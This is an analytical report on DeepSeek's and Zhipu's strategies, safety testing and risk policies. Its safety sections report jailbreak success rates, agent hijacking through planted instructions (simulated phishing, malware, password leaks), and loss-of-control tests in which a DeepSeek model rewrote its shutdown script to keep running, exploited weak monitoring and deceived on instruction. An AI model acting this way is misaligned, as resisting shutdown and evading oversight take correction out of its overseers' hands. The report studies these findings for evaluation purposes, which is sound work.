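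3. Keeping models closed would not protect a lead for long.
4. DeepSeek wants only a reasonable profit, and nobody else can run its models cheaply enough to take that away.

If all four are true, publishing the weights costs DeepSeek almost nothing and improves its chances of reaching AGI.

The point about staff has some support. In 2024 Liang said that researchers get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and in 2026 he described colleagues cheering in the company chat when DeepSeek cut one model's price by 75%. But a company can cut the price of a closed model too, and its researchers can win recognition with papers alone. And when Liang explained in 2026 why people stayed at DeepSeek, he credited their stock options.

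The wider community matters most for chips. Liang argued in 2024 that Nvidia leads because a whole Western industry works with it and knows what is coming next, while Chinese chipmakers have had only second-hand information. DeepSeek has since been rewriting its software in TileLang, a programming language that should make it much easier to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Huawei's engineers can also use an open model to test and improve their chips. The newsletter AI Proem describes DeepSeek's releases as shared research and development for the whole field, but this means rivals benefit too. Wu observes that a lab's own models become easier to replace when it makes models in general easy to replace, and by December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's.

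Events since 2024 have largely borne out the claim that closed models give no lasting protection. Open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind the best closed ones. But a few months' lead is worth a lot of money to a company that can renew it with every release. Liang himself said that being a few months earlier makes a difference, and he ranked time second, after cost, among the things that would eventually separate model companies. His roadmap poses a bigger problem for the claim, because if AI begins to speed up AI research, the leading lab may use its lead to pull further ahead, and other labs could no longer be able to catch up within months.

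The business case depends on the claim about profit. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a batch of hardware pays for itself in ten months. If the hardware lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost, the same figure Liang gave. An analysis DeepSeek published in 2025 comes to about 6.5 times, assuming every user paid R1's prices. Liang said that at a hundred times cost, other companies would run the same weights for less and take the customers, but at six times they can't make money. The newsletter writer Linas describes this pricing rule as turning open weights into a moat.

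Judging by Liang's own numbers, DeepSeek's price seems to be a weaker barrier to competitors. He thought costs at Alibaba or Tencent were several times DeepSeek's. If a certain amount of work costs DeepSeek 1 yuan in hardware and sells for 6, a competitor whose cost is 3 yuan can charge the same price and keep half. It would take thirty months to recover its outlay, which is a long time in this business and most of the life of a Huawei chip, which he put at three years at most. So the price discourages competitors without shutting them out, and it protects DeepSeek only while DeepSeek is much better than others at running its models. Liang also told the investors that he would happily explain to rivals how to reproduce its work.

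Liang may be showing restraint in his pricing, even with a sixfold return. During the meeting, someone wrote on the screen that ten months was too profitable. Liang agreed that there was room for a cut but saw little point in one, because everybody could already afford the price. He also believed that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, and he chose not to. If he is right, he is giving up a good deal of money. But open weights limit what he can charge whether or not he is restrained, because a doubled price would make it much more attractive for others to host the same model.

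### Idealism and business

Much of what Liang says sounds idealistic, and his conduct partly supports it. When user numbers surged in early 2025, DeepSeek kept the service running and did not try to profit from the new users.

DeepSeek's approach also has a commercial explanation. Wu argues that open models push down the price of every model, including closed ones, so labs have to compete on running models cheaply, which is what DeepSeek does best. *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* compares Liang's pricing to that of Costco, the American retailer that caps its markups so that nobody can undercut it. The post calls DeepSeek's restraint a great pitch to investors, since it promises them a share of something enormous without an expensive fight for consumers. It also suggests that a chip shortage may explain some of the restraint. A lab that can't buy enough chips to serve everyone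 gives up less by not chasing users.

Liang sees no conflict. "Restraint is a strategy", he told the investors, and those who take more will lose to those who take less. A company that needs 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one that is content with 1%, which will lose to one that is content with 0.1%, until the share is too small to sustain a company. The Costco post argues that this works only where customers can easily switch. Apple has kept high margins for two decades because its customers don't want to leave.

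Continual learning could give AI companies the same hold on their customers. A model that has spent two months learning how a business works would be as hard to replace as an experienced employee. Wu thinks the outcome will depend on who keeps the memory. Customers can take it to another model if they store it in their own systems in an open format, but not if the model's maker keeps it. Open weights would help because customers could run the model and keep its memory on their own machines.

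Liang's commitment to openness is less well established than his commitment to AGI, and his wording on it has softened. In 2024 he said, "We will not change to closed source." In 2026 he thought that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models and that the strongest "may also be open-sourced". Reuters reported this as "likely", Li described it as a plan, and the Costco post presented it as a refusal to go closed "ever". Reuters came closest to what he said. DeepSeek has not yet had to decide whether to give away a model clearly better than anyone else's.

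### Cheap intelligence, made in China

Liang has not described the future he hopes for in one place, but his remarks form a fairly definite picture. In this picture, AI becomes an ordinary, cheap commodity, and China makes more of it than anyone else and sells it for less, as it does with many other goods. Three or four Chinese companies compete to build the large models and earn modest profits, while thousands of others turn the models into products. DeepSeek is one of many very big companies, and nobody owns the whole industry. He told the investors that anyone who tried to keep the gains for themselves would be left behind by history. He envisions AI spreading widely, and nothing in this picture calls for a decisive advantage over America or anyone else.

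ChinaTalk goes somewhat further than Liang's words. It describes China's role as a "token factory", tokens being the small pieces of text by which companies bill for AI. That is a fair paraphrase of "largest producer", though he didn't use the phrase. ChinaTalk also thinks he implicitly assumes that future systems, including AGI, will be open, but he was talking about DeepSeek's own models and hedged about the strongest. It sees him settling into the role of a national champion, partly because he used the phrase "historic mission". In the Chinese text, the phrase refers to proving that the software for Chinese chips is good enough, which is patriotic but a much smaller claim.

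Liang said that AI able to learn continually could replace everyone, but he didn't say how people would then earn a living. He also didn't say whether DeepSeek would publish a model that can build its own successor. If it did, anyone with enough chips could start the same process.

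## DeepSeek: what the company has said and tested on safety

DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in 2025. Liang did not mention the dangers of AGI at a meeting with his investors in May 2026, but in late 2026 the company paid for an outside assessment of a V4 model and issued a policy on severe risks.

In this record, "safety" covers three things. The first is content control, which means keeping a chatbot from producing material that the authorities forbid, as Chinese law requires of public services. The second is preventing misuse, such as a person using the model to break into computers or make a weapon. The third is preventing loss of control, where the model acts against the wishes of the people in charge, for example by stopping them from shutting it down. A company can work hard on one of these and neglect the others, so a model that avoids every banned political subject may still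 help a hacker.

### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

DeepSeek published its most detailed results, which cover content control and misuse, in its September 2025 Nature paper on R1. On DeepSeek's own service, a filter checked each user's message against a list of keywords. If a message matched, the V3 model reviewed the exchange under eleven rules, and the system could withdraw the answer. One rule requires answers to comply with local laws and policies, another forbids help with weapons, drugs or hacking, and a third forbids predicting earthquakes or stock market crashes within the next six months. None of the rules concerns a model that resists its operators.

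To test the model, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, including gambling and threats to national security, and translated them into English. It then asked the questions again inside jailbreaks, wordings designed to keep a model from refusing. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage it judged unsafe.

| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
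|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 |

With its filter, R1 did about as well as the American models on direct questions and better than all of them against jailbreaks. But the filter doesn't come with the weights, so the first row shows how the model people downloaded performed. R1 was much easier to jailbreak than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. The training that taught R1 to reason may have weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

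The results on public benchmarks were similar but milder. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 on six of them with the filter and 85.9 without it, compared with 94.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its worst score without the filter was 35, on HarmBench. DeepSeek attributed that score to questions about copyright, since R1 would supply song lyrics on request.

DeepSeek acknowledged that open release creates a risk of misuse, and that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because they lack a filter. It advised developers who run R1 to build one themselves. Someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to follow this advice, though a bank or hospital may well do so.

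All these tests measured whether R1 would give a bad answer, but not how much the answer would help an attacker, which matters most for something like a biological weapon. They also show little about what DeepSeek checked before release, because it collected some of the comparison scores in April 2025, about three months after publishing R1's weights.

### The American tests

Outside researchers had found the same weakness early on, reporting in February 2025 that all their jailbreak attempts against DeepSeek had worked (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*).

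The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran a much larger comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

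CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This finding is about content control, and it shows why the three meanings need separating. US officials can treat an answer that satisfies a Chinese regulator as a security failing, and neither judgment indicates whether the model would help a criminal.

CAISI has a national interest in the outcome. Its tasks, as listed by NIST, include representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 results showed that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to be wary of which tests CAISI chose and which results it put first. It is a weaker reason to doubt the jailbreak figure, because DeepSeek's own tests found that R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time without the filter,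 and DeepSeek had no motive to make R1 look worse. The two sets of tests differ more on the American models, which DeepSeek found unsafe 12% to 30% of the time under jailbreaks. CAISI used different questions and mostly newer models, which may explain the gap.

CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation covered only capability and cost, not jailbreaks or hijacking. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

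### A warning about jobs, and a release without tests

DeepSeek's best-known public warning about AI concerns job losses, which fall outside all three senses of safety. Chen Deli, a senior researcher, gave it on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen. This was the company's first public appearance in almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). Chen said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its effect on society, as quoted in Business Today's *DeepSeek returns after year-long silence* (2025).

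Chen expected AI to help people in the near term, start replacing some of their work in five to ten years, and take over most of it in ten to twenty. He said technology companies would then have to act as "defenders", as translated in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. He wanted AI companies to tell the public which jobs would go first. According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, Chen also said that replacing the vast majority of jobs could be seen as the mark of the AI revolution's success. He thus saw mass job loss as both the expected result of his company's work and a danger that companies should help society face.

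It is hard to know how far Chen spoke for DeepSeek, but the company rarely sends anyone to conferences, so it probably knew roughly what he would say. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) thought the speech deserved attention partly because Beijing had long tried to keep the subject quiet. That makes it unlikely that Chen was just repeating an official line.

A few weeks later DeepSeek released V3.2, and its documentation did not mention any safety evaluation. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said skipping such tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run them and kept the results private. It also said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. The omission fits poorly with an industry pledge DeepSeek had signed a year earlier. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on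 AI Promises* (2025) says the pledge included testing for severe threats and being open about models' limits.

### Chinese tests of the 2026 models

Two Chinese testers published results on loss of control in autumn 2026. Fangcun AI, a safety group, found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But the model could still switch off shutdown software and exploit weak monitoring, and it followed instructions to deceive during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

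DeepSeek itself commissioned the other assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares V4 Pro 0813 with an April version of V4 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The fee, which DeepSeek and Concordia agreed in advance, did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto them. Concordia tested five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

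In all five, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work for good or bad purposes.

V4 Pro's protections were weaker than its modest capabilities might suggest. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the protective layer around a model on a company's own service, improved V4 Pro's resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open models.

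In the shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia warned that the model often detected that this benchmark was a test. This may lead a model to behave unusually well or to respond as if the scenario were a game, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Concordia tested the model through a paid connection and did not examine its weights. Since users can retrain an open model, the results without guardrails may still understate the risk of misuse. If "0813" is the model's release date, as the number in R1-0528 was, Concordia published its findings more than three months after that date, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

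### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, a week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning severe, society-wide harms. The summary names four risks, not including job losses: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer, change or shut down a model, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy, open release of strongest models to face stricter review"). DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is inclined to.

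For each of the four risks, DeepSeek assigns a new model to one of three tiers by comparing it with models from other companies:

- **L1:** weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open model but below the frontier. DeepSeek must compare the risk with a "red line", favour protections that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages.
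- **L3:** at or above the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it has documented a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

A new ethics committee must approve any open release in L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as security, legal and product, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek promises to publish a model card (a summary of a model's design, limits and test results) with every general-purpose release. Sources differ on which models must be tested without guardrails. 刘 writes that every model intended for open release must undergo such tests, while the technology outlet Zhidx lists them among the extra conditions for L2.

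The policy meets the definition of a safety framework, since it links test results to decisions about release. Its weakness is that a model's tier depends on how other models score. Suppose that on a test of hacking ability the best open model scores 60 and the best closed one 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 75, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1 even though it is no less dangerous. One argument for this is that releasing another model's weights adds little risk when those of a more capable model are already free to download. But if several labs reason this way, their releases can become more dangerous in small steps. DeepSeek has partly anticipated the problem and says it will record the cumulative effect of releases as well as the effect of each one.

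Concordia found V4 Pro 0813 weaker than the best open models in every area, so it would probably have been an L1 model and not needed the committee's approval. The real test will be a model that leads the field, the kind Liang told investors "may also be open-sourced".

The tiers may also leave out internal use, which matters most to Liang's plans. The policy is supposed to cover a model's whole life, but its published tiers govern open release and access through DeepSeek's website or paid API, and set no condition for internal use. DeepSeek wants each new model to help its own researchers first, and eventually to build its successor, so loss of control could become a problem inside the company before anyone considers a release.

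### Explaining the record

Indifference to safety explains some of this history, especially DeepSeek's release of V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests. It doesn't explain why the company wrote more than a thousand test questions for R1, published an 86% failure rate, or paid Concordia for findings it could not veto.

It is plausible that DeepSeek privately tests its models for content control and ordinary misuse. It said it had built its R1 question set to monitor the model's safety, and it would be odd to stop using it. There is also some evidence of private testing for extreme risks. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking ability without publishing the results. This single anonymous account doesn't establish how thorough those tests were,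 or whether DeepSeek repeated them for V3.2.

DeepSeek may also have thought that its models were not yet dangerous enough to require publishing such results. The models trailed the American frontier, and the tier system similarly assumes that a model weaker than those already available needs less scrutiny. DeepSeek no longer assumes that frontier models in general are not yet dangerous. It opens the policy, as quoted in TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) ("DeepSeek issues AI systemic risk management policy"), by citing growing research suggesting that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm.

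The most likely account is that DeepSeek tested for content and everyday misuse throughout, did at least some private testing for extreme risks, and said little publicly about those risks until its models came closer to the frontier. Outside pressure may have contributed to the change. The four risks in the policy closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for the most capable models, and DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares.

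Dated records of tests on V3.2 and the first V4 models would show how much DeepSeek had been testing in private. If it believed that its models were not yet dangerous, its testing should become much more thorough once a model reaches L2, and it should publish the results with the weights instead of months later. A model card with little detail for an L2 model would again suggest indifference. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with business, so the strongest evidence of commitment would be DeepSeek delaying or cancelling a release because of a test result.

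## Zhipu: AGI as the summit and safety as one of four priorities

On 21 May 2024, Zhipu and fifteen other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By signing, it promised to publish a safety framework, two and a half years before DeepSeek published one. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has since spoken more openly than DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng about the dangers of advanced AI, while announcing an equally ambitious plan to build it.

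### What the signatories promised

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Each also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It would assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing or deploying it only if safeguards brought the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards could do that, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

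Suppose a company's threshold is that no model may enable an untrained person to make a nerve agent, and tests show that its new model can. The company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter, and tests again. It can rely on both safeguards only if it keeps the model closed, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's filter and train away the refusals. The commitments permit open release, but anyone who takes them seriously has to judge an open model by how dangerous it is without its safeguards.

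Before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the companies were to publish a safety framework showing how they were keeping these voluntary commitments. They could leave out details that were commercially sensitive or dangerous to reveal, but they were supposed to share those with trusted bodies such as their own governments.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said at the signing that developing "robust safety measures" had to be a priority, so that AI would respect human values and ethics. His statement appears in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which quotes 25 people. Only Zhang mentioned AGI, but he did not mention thresholds or what would make Zhipu stop.

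### No published framework

Zhipu missed the Paris deadline and had still not published a framework sixteen months later, in June 2026. There is no public sign that it has done so since.

Zhipu has changed its account of whether it has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI companies for its safety ratings. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Zhipu described its framework as published and partly in force. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could not find the framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, lists Zhipu among the signatories that had published nothing. In the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

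| Zhipu's answer on | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published yet |
| Plan for keeping AGI controllable | Internal; unpublished because Zhipu's models are not yet AGI | Internal; unpublished because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
| Technical safety team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with at least ten technical staff, working on product safety |
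| Live emergency drill in the past year | Not claimed | Held |

The 2025 answer probably came from a loose reading of the question, not an attempt to deceive. The form had no option for a framework that existed only inside the company, so someone with a draft may have chosen the next option up. Zhipu had also signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a domestic pledge of December 2024, and may have been referring to that pledge.

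Zhipu may well have internal rules. In both years it told the institute that it has a written policy of notifying the regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The question defined this as a level of risk that bars release under the company's own framework, so the answer makes sense only if Zhipu has such a threshold. But outsiders cannot tell where it is, although the Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company had exceeded its own thresholds.

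Zhipu's reasons for withholding its AGI plan are weak. If a company waits until its models are AGI to publish its plan, outsiders can criticise the plan only when it is already in use. Uncertainty about the solutions is a better reason to publish a draft than to keep one private. The leading Western labs don't have a complete plan to show either. Future of Life Institute researchers found no explicit strategy for ensuring control of AGI at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although all three had published frameworks and considerable related research.

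Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the time of METR's list, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered part of what a framework would. Zhipu was one of the four that had published neither, along with Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Several of the companies with frameworks have since weakened their promises to pause, so publishing one doesn't guarantee much. But outsiders noticed those changes because they could compare the old text with the new, which they can't do for Zhipu.

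The institute's panel of seven experts gave Zhipu a D-minus overall, placing it fifth of nine companies, ahead of DeepSeek. The experts found Zhipu more open than other Chinese developers and credited its preparations for emergencies. They also called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI, though the report makes the same criticism of Alibaba and DeepSeek in the same words. The evidence for these grades ends on 3 June 2026, five weeks before Tang set out his views on safety.

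### "The Giant Wave Has Come"

Tang's letter of 11 July 2026, "The Giant Wave Has Come" (巨浪已来), is the fullest statement of Zhipu's mission. 36Kr obtained and published the full text, and the financial site Wallstreetcn republished it the same day. Tang addressed the letter to Zhipu's staff and to "partners who care about the future of AI", so he evidently expected outsiders to read it.

The timing supports this. Two days before the letter, Zhipu sold new shares worth about HK$31.4 billion after costs, more than six times what its January listing raised. Zimubang's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("the Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move 'three great mountains'") interprets the letter as explaining how Zhipu would spend this money. Zhipu had spent over 93% of the January proceeds in less than six months.

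Tang presents Zhipu as a company that makes unfashionable choices and sticks to them. It grew out of a laboratory that ran an academic search system on one desktop computer in 2006, and it committed to a language model with over 100 billion parameters before ChatGPT existed. He writes that on the day of the listing, while others rang the bell, Zhipu started again from zero, returning to basic research on models. His new two-year plan, called "Touch High" (摸高), puts AGI ahead of quick income from applications.

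He calls his definition of AGI plain but harsh. AGI is "not the wisdom of one genius" but the sum of all human intelligence, and it should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. He says this second part is the only standard for judging whether anyone has reached the summit. The two parts don't quite fit together, since relativity was largely the work of one genius. A system could make a discovery like relativity and still fall short of humanity's combined knowledge of medicine, law and farming. The relativity test is more useful because people could recognise when a system had passed it. Both parts are far more demanding than Liang's hope that AGI will be able to build the next version of the model.

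Tang sees three peaks on the way to this summit, and each is also a spending priority.

The first is long tasks, in which a model plans and works for weeks, months or years. His example is a model that learns how a top security expert thinks and applies that skill without tiring to find flaws in software. Zhipu plans to develop a new kind of memory so that a model can learn, act and remember throughout a project. He wants the model to break a goal such as designing a new cancer drug into thousands of smaller tasks by itself.

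Autonomous agent systems come next. These are large groups of agents that work around the clock. Tang earlier talked about the one-person company, where one person directs many AIs, but he now expects fully automated companies. Zhipu intends to build a "society" of thousands of agents with different skills and personalities that debate, check each other's code and share out computing power. Zimubang points out that more agents also mean more confusion and repeated work, and that agents can reinforce each other's mistakes. It sees organisation as the hard part, such as deciding which agent grants permissions and which one checks the results.

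The last peak is self-evolution, which Tang calls the hardest and most tempting. He says AI that trains AI has already taken shape, as models write code, prepare data and train themselves. This may use more computing power, but it saves people's time, and he considers speed the most important thing in the field. Zhipu plans a "factory" for synthetic data (training material that models produce) because good human data is running out. It also plans self-play, in which AIs improve by competing with each other. It wants to let a system restructure its own code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, so that its evolution can escape "the physical limits of human engineers".

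Tang and Liang have much the same goal but disagree about the obstacles. Liang told his investors that nobody had found a working method for continual learning. Tang writes that the problem is gradually dissolving, because companies now update their models so often that this comes close to continual learning. Frequent updates would not be enough in Liang's story about the new employee. A model that Zhipu retrained every month could be up to date on the world in general but still lack information about the office where it works. It couldn't identify Xiao Wang unless someone had put him in the training data.

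Beyond the peaks, Tang expects AI to learn what "I" means, then to approach human emotion and finally consciousness, on the way to superintelligence. He supports this with a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, which argues that superintelligence could emerge just from having enough AGI systems. If the number of running systems grew tenfold each year, it would reach 100 million after five years, which implies a start of about a thousand. Systems that think quickly and copy experience to one another effortlessly might then be superintelligent as a group, even if no single one were smarter than a person.

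The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Tang is at least a partial exception, because he treats superintelligence as the destination and calls the trend towards it irreversible.

### The safety passage

Tang's fourth priority is what TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) translates as "extreme safety governance". He writes that it is the one he most wants to stress. The passage is short, and its main commitments are these:

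- AI must serve human welfare and national strategy, a rule Tang says Zhipu has had since its founding.
- Zhipu rejects safety "patches" attached to the outside of a model. It will write human ethics, social norms and the country's laws and regulations into the model's value function as base axioms.
- It plans to put resources on the scale of ten billion (百亿级) into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision.
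- It will take part in international AI governance and guard against misuse.

Tang adds that progress towards superintelligence must go together with research on "superalignment", which means getting systems much more capable than people to act as people intend. He says this is urgent because a leading foreign lab has held back its best model over the risks. He most likely means Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. He concludes that a technology powerful enough to change civilisation will survive, and people will be allowed to use it, only if it is safe.

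"Axioms" and "value function" sound more exact than they are. In mathematics, an axiom is a starting assumption that nothing later can overturn, but a developer has nowhere to write one into a language model. Developers reward some answers and discourage others, which shifts the model's billions of parameters a little each time. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, so it depends on what the developer chose to reward. Tang's sentence therefore describes a plan to teach ethics and law during training, which other labs also try to do, but not how Zhipu would make these values as firm as axioms.

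The preference for built-in values makes practical sense for a company that publishes its weights. Unlike DeepSeek's filter for R1, values learned in training are part of the weights that users download, though jailbreaks and retraining can still defeat them.

Zhipu's existing safety work looks more like the patches Tang rejects. In its 2026 survey answers, the company listed the Safety Center's tasks as preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful text) and running an online safety controller. At least two of these operate outside the model. Tang could sensibly reply that he was describing where Zhipu is going, and that the company should keep its defences outside the model until those inside it are reliable, but he didn't write this.

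He also doesn't rank ethics, social norms and law. Suppose a historian asks a GLM model about an event that Chinese rules forbid it to discuss. Honesty, which most people would count as part of ethics, is a reason to answer, but the law forbids it. If ethics and law are both axioms, they conflict here, and Zhipu has to decide in training which takes priority. Because the weights are open, that decision also affects users in countries where the law doesn't apply.

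### Looking for the ten billion

The pledge on interpretability is the most concrete part of the passage, but it is still vague. Tang gives no currency or deadline, though the plan as a whole covers two years. "Resources" could include computing power as well as money, and "on the scale of" could cover a wide range of amounts. If he meant ten billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion), the pledge would equal more than a third of the money from the July share sale, or about six years of income for Zhipu's model platform at the March 2026 rate.

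Zhipu told investors that it would spend the July money by the end of 2027. Zimubang lists three stated purposes: core research and computing infrastructure, commercial expansion and acquisitions, and working capital. Interpretability could fall under core research, but safety isn't listed as a separate purpose. Commercial expansion is listed, although Tang's letter two days later played down short-term income.

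Zhipu had little to build on when he wrote it. The Future of Life Institute counted papers published from 2023 to May 2026 on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 4 from Alibaba and none from Zhipu. The count may miss work that Tang's colleagues published through Tsinghua, and it excludes some related subjects, such as hallucination. But a company with a serious interpretability programme would normally have produced at least one paper in that time. The only safety team Zhipu described had ten or more technical staff and worked on products, so spending billions on interpretability would mean creating a new research group, using enormous computing power, or both.

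By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the spending had begun. Five months is long enough to appoint someone to lead the programme, advertise jobs or publish a research agenda, though too short to expect major results. Zhipu could also partly clarify whether it is spending the money by listing interpretability separately in its next annual report. Until it takes a step like these, the pledge shows little more than that Tang wants staff and investors to associate Zhipu with safety research.

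### Humanity and national strategy

Tang presents human welfare and national strategy together, as if serving one meant serving the other. Near the end of the letter, he says Zhipu wants to climb high enough to guard national security, and a few lines later he says the height it reaches will belong to all humanity.

These aims conflict whenever a state wants to keep a capability to itself. Tang objects that frontier intelligence shouldn't belong to a few people, or be something that "a few rules" can take back at any time. He was probably thinking of the United States, where the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. But his objection also applies to China's government, which held talks in 2026 about restricting foreign access to Chinese models. If those talks led to a ban on publishing the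 weights of the best models, Zhipu would have to give up either its openness or its service to national strategy.

Tang would probably reply that Chinese strategy already favours sharing. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that AI should become "an international public good that benefits humanity". As long as that remains the policy, a Chinese company can serve the state by publishing its models. But this makes Zhipu's promise to humanity depend on a policy that others control. The letter contains no hint of what the company would do if the policy changed, and a founder in China could hardly say publicly that he would resist.

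US officials have accused Zhipu of supporting China's armed forces, which the company denies. A rule that AI must serve national strategy would not by itself exclude military work. Several American labs have also dropped their bans on military use since 2024.

### Openness as a source of safety

Tang writes that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and supervising in the open, not from closed technology and barriers. He cites GLM-5.2, Zhipu's strongest model at the time, which the company was releasing under the MIT licence, as proof of its attitude. The licence lets anyone download the model, change it and sell services based on it.

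Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the opposite case for years. According to Zimubang, he told the US Senate in July 2023 that open-source AI was a very dangerous path. He argues that a company can't recall published weights or monitor who uses them. He repeated the warning about Chinese models in June 2026, after the release of GLM-5.2.

The letter makes this objection more pressing than Tang seems to notice. His example of an exciting long task is finding software flaws without rest, and he cites a foreign lab's decision to hold back a model as a reason for urgency about safety. Yet he also celebrates giving Zhipu's best model to everyone. That model, GLM-5.2, did not match Mythos overall. The security company Semgrep found it level with Mythos on some benchmarks for detecting flaws, a result that caused a big argument in the industry, while the British government's testers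 placed it some months behind closed models in hacking ability. With a gap of months, Zhipu could soon publish a model with the hacking abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release freely.

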